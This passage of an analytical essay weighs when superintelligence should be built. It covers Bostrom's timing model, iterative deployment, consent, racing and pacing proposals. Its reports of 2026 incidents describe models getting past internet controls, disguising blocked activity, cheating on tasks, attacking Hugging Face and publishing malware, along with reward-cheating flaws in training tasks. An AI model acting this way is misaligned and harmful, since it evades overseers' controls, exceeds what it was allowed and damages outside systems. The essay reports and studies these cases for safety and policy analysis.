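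That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defence of the paper's conclusions, some of which leave out the qualification. For example, the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this applies only to someone who ignores future generations. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made this complaint in the discussion. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. On the 97 per cent calculation, a medieval kingdom should have risked killing everyone on Earth for a 4 per cent chance of an elixir that would let them live for 1,400 years. If the gamble had failed, none of us would exist, and the calculation does not include that loss.

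Another participant pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the expected share of people who die. The model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Yet the first seems worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because about 250 million people would survive the second and could rebuild.

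Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call the result "acceptable". He suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were the same. He may be right, but the example still shows that life expectancy is a poor guide to either decision.

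A little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who reprogrammed the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

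How much people care about the distant future is hard to establish. Bostrom argued in the discussion that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and the 10 per cent example suggests that even modest concern would rule out most of the shortest waits.

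People alive today have conflicting interests too. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then under the simplified rule an 80-year-old with a 6 per cent yearly chance of dying should wait about three years, while a healthy 20-year-old should wait more than 20. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the badly off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

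### Longer lives without superintelligence, and worse outcomes than death

The surgery comparison assumes that the disease has no other treatment. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom tests this by supposing that the ordinary death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year once the system exists. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years, it becomes 6.3 years, or almost 15 if the discount rate is 1.5 per cent instead of 3. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, as one critic complained in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He told another critic that longevity research would be a good way to reduce the harm done by waiting, but that progress has been slow.

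The model also assumes that either everyone dies or everyone gets a very long life. Participants in the discussion suggested other outcomes, such as a few rich people keeping the treatments for themselves, or a small group using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everybody else forever. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk of misalignment.

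If the risk doesn't fall during the delay, *k* is zero and the simplified rule favours launching at any level of risk. Bostrom's full formula favours launching up to a risk of 97 per cent. Someone who is pessimistic about safety research and cares only about people alive today therefore gets the same advice as an optimist who thinks the risk is tiny. For anyone who cares about later generations, the same pessimism is a reason not to build the system.

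### Counting future generations

The simplified rule can also represent a view that counts future generations if *m* is given a different value. On this view, a person's death during the delay is still a loss, but other people will live after them. Humanity's survival matters most, so *m* becomes the chance per year that something other than AI destroys humanity. Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent and the risk from superintelligence again starts at 50 per cent.

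| Yearly fall in risk | Wait counting only people alive today | Wait counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 8.4 years |

In the top row, the two views agree on every fact but differ by 170 years on when to introduce the technology. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) similarly showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

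Counting future generations doesn't always favour a long delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers that build up during a delay. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he concluded that selfish people should accept an even higher risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances, because a richer world would spend more on protecting itself and so get through its most dangerous period sooner.

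A pause could also become permanent, as Bostrom fears. Someone who thinks that losing superintelligence for ever would be nearly as bad as extinction should add the yearly chance of a permanent pause to *m*. If that chance and the other dangers total 1 per cent a year, the wait in the middle row falls from 38 years to about 17.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a society choosing how long to use AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long society should use it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

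As a simple example, suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and people today value a year of life at six times their yearly income. If society stops using AI, incomes stop growing and the danger ends. Society should stop when a year of life has become worth ten times a year's income, because 10 per cent more income then exactly offsets a 1 per cent risk of death.

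If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. By then, incomes would have grown about 55-fold, but there would be a 33 per cent chance that everyone had died. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes would be up by 57 per cent and there would be about a 4 per cent chance that everyone had died. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable.

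People who already live comfortably have less to gain from more income and still have their lives to lose, which is an argument for caution if AI mainly makes people richer. If AI also reduces death rates, Jones finds that society should accept a much higher total risk, since AI would then be saving lives as well as endangering them. Whether people find a 20 per cent risk of extinction tolerable may therefore depend a good deal on whether they expect superintelligence to raise incomes or cure ageing.

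## Releasing AI in steps: the claim and the record

If nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence, people have good reason to learn all they can from weaker systems first. OpenAI bases its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on this idea. The company releases successively stronger systems so that it and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. Iterative deployment is the best-known form of proceed-and-adapt in the AI industry, and events in 2026 tested several of its assumptions.

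### From GPT-2 to the 2026 principles

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the decision, explains that releasing the model in stages left time between versions to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI published a medium version in May and a large one in August, when it wrote that malicious use of that version could change its plans for the largest. It released the largest in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

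OpenAI did not fully control the timetable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outside researchers fully or partly reproduced GPT-2 during those months, and that one of them announced he would publish his copy.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI turned the practice into a general policy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It said it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

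In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a fuller justification. The company no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. If it did, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. But if AGI is one point in a series of gradually improving systems, OpenAI argued, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

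Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected to this account. He said the release was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He denied that the release had anything to do with expecting a sudden leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the statement dismissed concerns as alarmist unless somebody had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that otherwise the rule would be to "just keep shipping".

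Brundage seems right about what OpenAI did. It published a small model, watched what happened and published a larger one. Its motives were mixed. In 2019 Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. So the GPT-2 release was partly a rehearsal for handling AGI, though people can rehearse for gradual change as well as sudden change.

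In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes closer to Brundage's version. He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

The caution may have been sensible even if the worry was misplaced. Suppose that in 2019 there was a 5 per cent chance that publishing everything at once would do 100 units of harm, that releasing in stages would prevent half of it, and that the nine-month delay would lose one unit of benefit. Releasing in stages would then prevent 2.5 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit lost. It would be the right decision, although 19 times out of 20 it would later look unnecessary. A company that becomes less cautious each time this happens will be badly prepared when the harm is real.

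Altman's principles also broaden the policy. He writes that society has to understand and integrate each level of AI capability, which "requires time", and that people should use strong models to secure software and prepare defences against new pathogens. He expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This commits him to waiting for safety in some circumstances, but he doesn't specify which.

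### What the policy assumes

The case for releasing AI in steps depends on four premises:

1. Progress is continuous, so no system is a great leap beyond the one before.
2. Lessons from one model carry over to the next.
3. Society has time to absorb each step.
4. Developers can withdraw a release that goes badly.

Releasing AI in steps can replace one enormous experiment with many small ones if progress is gradual, lessons from one model apply to the next, society has time to respond, and developers can withdraw a model. If progress comes in leaps or lessons don't carry over, experience with old models is a poor guide to new ones. If society has no time to respond or developers can't withdraw a model, people may learn about a harm without being able to do much about it.

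### Smooth progress, sudden abilities

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, since some new systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. The last stage of the GPT-2 release only doubled the size of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* gives GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as plausible examples of larger jumps.

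Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. He mainly worries about future jumps in capability. Safety methods may stop working around the time models become capable enough for a failure to be dangerous, because greater capability could cause both.

A dangerous ability can also appear suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20 steps and a model has to get every one right.

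| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Continuity helps developers only if they use a measure that shows it. The number of completed break-ins would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, but measuring the individual steps of a break-in would give developers plenty of warning.

The public may also face larger steps than the developer does. If a company builds three systems but releases only the third, the public has to adjust to all three improvements at once.

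### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

The best evidence for learning from use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

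In one case, staff told the model to report a result only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the instructions of the public competition it was working on, which were to post results on a public website. It spent about an hour finding a way past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met such controls. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised its activity after a scanner blocked it. Each action could look acceptable by itself, so safeguards that checked actions one at a time missed the overall plan.

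OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before its report.

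The case counts against the premise that lessons carry over, because tests designed for models that gave up easily were a poor guide to a more persistent one. OpenAI had conceded this in 2025, when it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". But the case also supports the policy's central claim, because real use revealed faults that testing had missed and the company fixed many of them.

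OpenAI's experience doesn't support wide release, because the company learned all this from a limited number of its own employees, whom it could watch closely and cut off at once. If staff run 5,000 sessions a week and the model misbehaves in one session out of 500, they will see about ten failures a week, which is enough to study the problem. Ten million public sessions a week would produce 20,000 failures but teach the company little more about this fault. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy using AI, which understates what a small, closely watched group can find.

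Wide use is still better at revealing rare faults. If the model misbehaves in one session per million, the staff would take nearly four years on average to see it once, while the public would see it ten times a week. This is a reason for developers to expand access after they have dealt with the common failures, and to keep monitoring the model as they do. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned Nolan that gradual release may still expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it.

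### Time to adjust and the power to withdraw

Releasing AI in smaller steps doesn't help if the steps come faster. OpenAI took nine months to release four sizes of GPT-2. Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September it had moved on to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1. If a regulator needs 18 months to respond to a new capability and a stronger model arrives every three months, the regulator will be six models behind when it finishes.

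Even the developers have had trouble keeping up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing training tasks for its models faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. Since the company needed this pause to check its own work, it can hardly expect schools and hospitals to adjust to AI without one.

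Releases can also shorten the time available. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to attract enormous money and attention to AI. If so, a release meant to give society practice also brought the next systems closer. He thinks OpenAI deploys iteratively mainly because it is good business, and that safety happens to favor the same policy for now. If he is right, the company would have a strong reason to continue even if safety no longer favored it.

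A developer can withdraw a model only if it has not published the weights. This is why Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly move faster when they keep the weights private. GPT-2 was in between, because OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published the weights, but it could withhold the next one.

Switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its result on the public website, OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by a rival company's AI model. The spread was harmless only because the result was a faster way to train a small language model.

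### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that their models could do harm even before release. On 8 July, OpenAI started testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

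Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to discover its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved on 20 July, the day it published its encouraging report on the long-running model. The company was evidently watching some uses of its models much more carefully than others.

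METR's findings are detailed but incomplete. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In September it described four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during hacking tests built by the same partner. The partner had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

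The company at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Its audits before release had not found misalignment this severe.

Such failures are hard to find even in a company's own records. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six test runs out of roughly 141,000. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the six.

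There is some evidence that developers can learn from these cases. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement but still far too high. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real incident.

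A rule that applied only at release would have missed most of this harm, because it wouldn't cover models that a company never plans to release. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. One of the Anthropic models was also a research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

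A stricter release rule could even make such accidents more likely if it led companies to run more tests without making the tests safer. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so a model under test may be more dangerous than the same model after release. Both supporters of proceeding and supporters of waiting, who usually ask for more testing, therefore need rules for how tests are run.

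Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, until it had better safeguards. It now asks its partners to check before each test that the model has no unintended internet access, that the task is possible, and that someone or something can stop the model in real time. These precautions are sensible, and most would have made sense before the accidents too.

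The cases of 2026 suggest that people need to consider safety at several points, because the model's surroundings and safeguards change at each.

| Stage | Who has access | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers and evaluators | The Hugging Face attack | Isolation from outside systems |
| Internal use | The company's staff | OpenAI's long-running model | Close monitoring and a quick pause |
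| Selective release | Chosen outside organisations | Mythos Preview | Careful choice of users |
| General release | The public | Fable 5 | Safeguards built into the service |

### Does European law cover testing?

The European Commission may soon have to decide whether the EU's AI Act applies before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies.

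It asked in October. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. Its questions to developers include whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The companies may have a defence, because MLex (2026) reports that the act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of AI that nobody has put on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents are outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument looks easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack and has since been released by OpenAI, than about the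 prototype that led the attack.

The exemption reasonably spares university laboratories a regulator's attention every time they train a small model, since an experiment that stays in the laboratory rarely hurts anyone outside it. But it applies based on whether a model is on the market, even though the danger comes from what the model can do and what it can reach. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for ordinary research and withdraw it for highly capable models tested without safeguards. California's suit against OpenAI avoids the problem by relying on public nuisance law.

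Regulators also have trouble finding out what happens before release. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

### What two months could buy

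Selective release, as with Mythos Preview, falls between internal use and general release. The two months between Mythos Preview's release to chosen defenders in April 2026 and Fable 5's public release in June could be valuable.

Defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. How much this helps depends on how fast organisations install the fixes. Suppose fixes are ready at the start and organisations install them at a steady rate, after three months on average. About 49 per cent would be protected after two months, and 86 per cent after six. But many flaws still had no fix by June, because maintainers were already overwhelmed with reports, so fewer organisations were protected after two months than this calculation suggests.

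The delay also gave Anthropic time to improve its security. It began a company-wide effort in early April, partly because Mythos was now worth stealing. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. A company can do this without delaying a release, but it is easier when product teams are not preparing for millions of new users.

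The company could also watch how a few dozen organisations used the model before it settled on safeguards for everyone. This is similar to what OpenAI learned from its own staff, with the advantage that outside users have different systems and needs. But defenders chosen for their good intentions can't show how criminals would try to get around the safeguards.

Two months is short compared with the time most of these tasks take. But if open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, two months is about 30 to 50 per cent of the head start that defenders could have had. Fable 5's safeguards may preserve some of the rest, provided attackers can't get around them.

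Releasing a model only to trusted users reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but it does little to stop the model from acting recklessly on their behalf. Trusted partners can use Mythos 5 without the safeguards that protect the public from hacking, and the model did the most serious damage in Anthropic's tests when those safeguards were absent. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for the partners who already had the model.

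The company also decides who counts as a defender. The US government planned to use Mythos to look for software flaws, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, while The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Office struggled for months to get access. A small hospital has even less chance of getting access, although it may need the help more than a large software company.

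## Who decides, and what if rivals do not wait

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to defend themselves, and nobody consulted the patients of the hospitals it left out. When a developer takes a risk, other people bear much of it, and many of them think they should have a say. Competition complicates this, because a country that decides to wait can bind only its own companies.

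### Consent to a shared risk

Arguing against Bostrom, Häggström pointed out that a surgeon asks the patient before operating. A company that builds a system that might kill everyone endangers eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it. Supporters of waiting conclude that these people should have a say before anyone builds such a system.

The usual objection is that requiring unanimous consent would rule out almost everything. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death and can't ask them all for permission. If each person in a city of a million had a veto and only one in 100,000 used it, ten people could stop every new bus route.

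In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right does not give each person a veto. He thinks the exposure can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because the people endangered by other drivers also benefit from the roads. A factory that poisons a village's water to make goods for people elsewhere fails it.

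On Hansson's view, a plan for sharing the benefits of advanced AI is part of what would justify taking the risk at all. If AI cures diseases and the cures reach everyone, a farmer in Malawi might reasonably regard the risk as part of a fair bargain. But the risk is unfair to her if the profits go to shareholders and she shares only in the danger, even if the total benefits are enormous.

Other philosophers ask whether a gamble is in each person's interest before the outcome is known. Johann Frick has defended this approach with the example of mass vaccination. Suppose a vaccine cuts every child's chance of dying from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, including deaths from the vaccine itself. The parents of each child have good reason to accept it, although it will probably kill a few children. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation for superintelligence is similar, except that people's interests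 diverge, since an 80-year-old should accept the gamble much sooner than a 20-year-old. A gamble can also be in someone's interest without having their consent, just as a patient may refuse an operation that would help.

In practice, societies settle such conflicts by voting, and Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population extends this. Elected governments already permit power stations and motorways over the objections of people who live nearby. But the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and children and future generations can't vote anywhere. So a vote in Congress would come much closer to consent from the people at risk if the danger were local than if it were global.

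OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes rather than left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower progress in AI. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) asked 3,128 adults what the government should put first. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, while 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. SCSP exists to help the United States compete in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer.

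That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about the technology. A combined 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

Neither question mentioned the main drawbacks of waiting. Someone who favours "rules for safety and data security" may not want to delay a cancer drug by five years, or to slow down if China does not. The surveys are good evidence that most Americans don't want AI companies to go as fast as they can, but weak evidence of how long a delay they would support.

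### Would waiting alone make things worse?

The strongest practical objection to waiting is that a less careful developer will build the technology first. Amodei made a version of this objection in a January 2026 essay. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the essay as saying that democracies have to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

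Suppose a company thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. It also thinks a year of safety research would halve either figure. If only one of the two waits, the other finishes first. If both wait or both go ahead, each has an even chance of finishing first. The company would then estimate the risk of catastrophe as follows.

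| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 7.5% | 20% |
| Company goes ahead | 10% | 15% |

If the rival is going ahead, the company should too, because waiting would raise the risk from 15 to 20 per cent. But the risk is lowest if both wait. A rival that distrusted the company equally would reason the same way, so each would be willing to wait if it were sure the other was waiting. The desire for profit or power makes waiting harder, because the winner gets benefits that these figures don't include.

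The argument for going ahead depends on four assumptions:

1. The rival is close behind.
2. The rival is less careful.
3. The two cannot agree to wait together.
4. A developer could not make its system much safer by using up its lead.

The leading American companies are so close that any one of them would soon lose its place if it stopped, but China is further behind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in the ability to make the most advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

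A company with a lead of more than a year could wait a year and still finish first, which would cut the risk in the example to 5 per cent. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason for the United States to refuse a delay of a few months, but it does make it doubtful that the country could safely wait five years by itself.

Racing may not preserve America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal the most powerful ones soon after they are built. If companies slowed down while they improved their security, the lead could grow.

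People often assume that the rival is less careful, but give little evidence for it. American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have disclosed most of the serious accidents described so far. This doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer, since they may have had accidents that nobody disclosed. If the rival in the example also had a 10 per cent risk, the company would gain no safety by hurrying, because the risk would be the same whoever went first. Amodei's separate worry, that autocratic states would use powerful AI for repression, would remain even if their engineers were perfectly careful.

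A lead also protects people only if the leader uses it to work on safety. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting leaves the company's own risk at 10 per cent. If the research is productive but the leader uses its advantage to release new models faster, its supposedly greater care gives the public little protection.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued in its new policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

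According to TIME, the policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic both led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. That exception makes sense because the competition argument is weakest for a leader. But it leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead and how large the risk is.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

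Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can improve the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices because employees and customers prefer companies that have them. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

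The race to the top can spread practices that have few drawbacks for a company or help it attract staff. It is less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that paused would lose its position. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise implies that competition had made a demanding commitment too hard to keep alone. This is a good argument for rules that bind every competitor, and by the autumn Amodei was asking for such rules.

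### Proposals for pacing

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control how quickly AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers" but that people had to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

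The AI Futures Project then suggested four measures that the United States could take by itself.

| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | It also stops safety research that needs computing power |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research may also make models more capable |
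| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Maximum risk | No company may run more than a 1% existential risk per month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

The project would start with the simplest measures and work towards the risk limit, its preferred measure if regulators can manage it. A risk limit rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. For instance, a company that catches a model trying to sabotage its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model instead of just delaying the next one. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power is a cruder measure but harder to manipulate.

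The project admits that 1 per cent a month is "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow only about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It recommends strict pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strict pacing should start now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argues that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra "year or two" of work could greatly reduce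 the danger.

He proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic has begun the first. The second needs government support because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. In his November essay, he also called for laws setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

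Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because companies can abandon the accord, it gives little reassurance to one that fears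 losing to a careless rival.

### Could pacing keep risk low without losing the lead?

Li Gan uses an economic model to test whether a regulator could make two promises about pacing at once, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The first is to cap the monthly hazard, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in a given month if they haven't already. The second is that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up.

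In Gan's scenario, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. The ceiling on this risk is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. The ceiling alone guarantees little safety, because if all three stayed at it for the full 30 months that the deadline allows, the total risk would be about 77 per cent.

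In the safest policy that Gan examines in detail, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development work that would have taken half of the company's computing power now takes an eighth, and the company devotes the rest to safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. At exactly 69 per cent, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the basic scenario. If research is as productive as assumed, the remaining risk is 2 per cent. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

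Under the policy, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services would resume when computing power is far greater. A company could hardly survive that long without revenue unless somebody else paid its costs.

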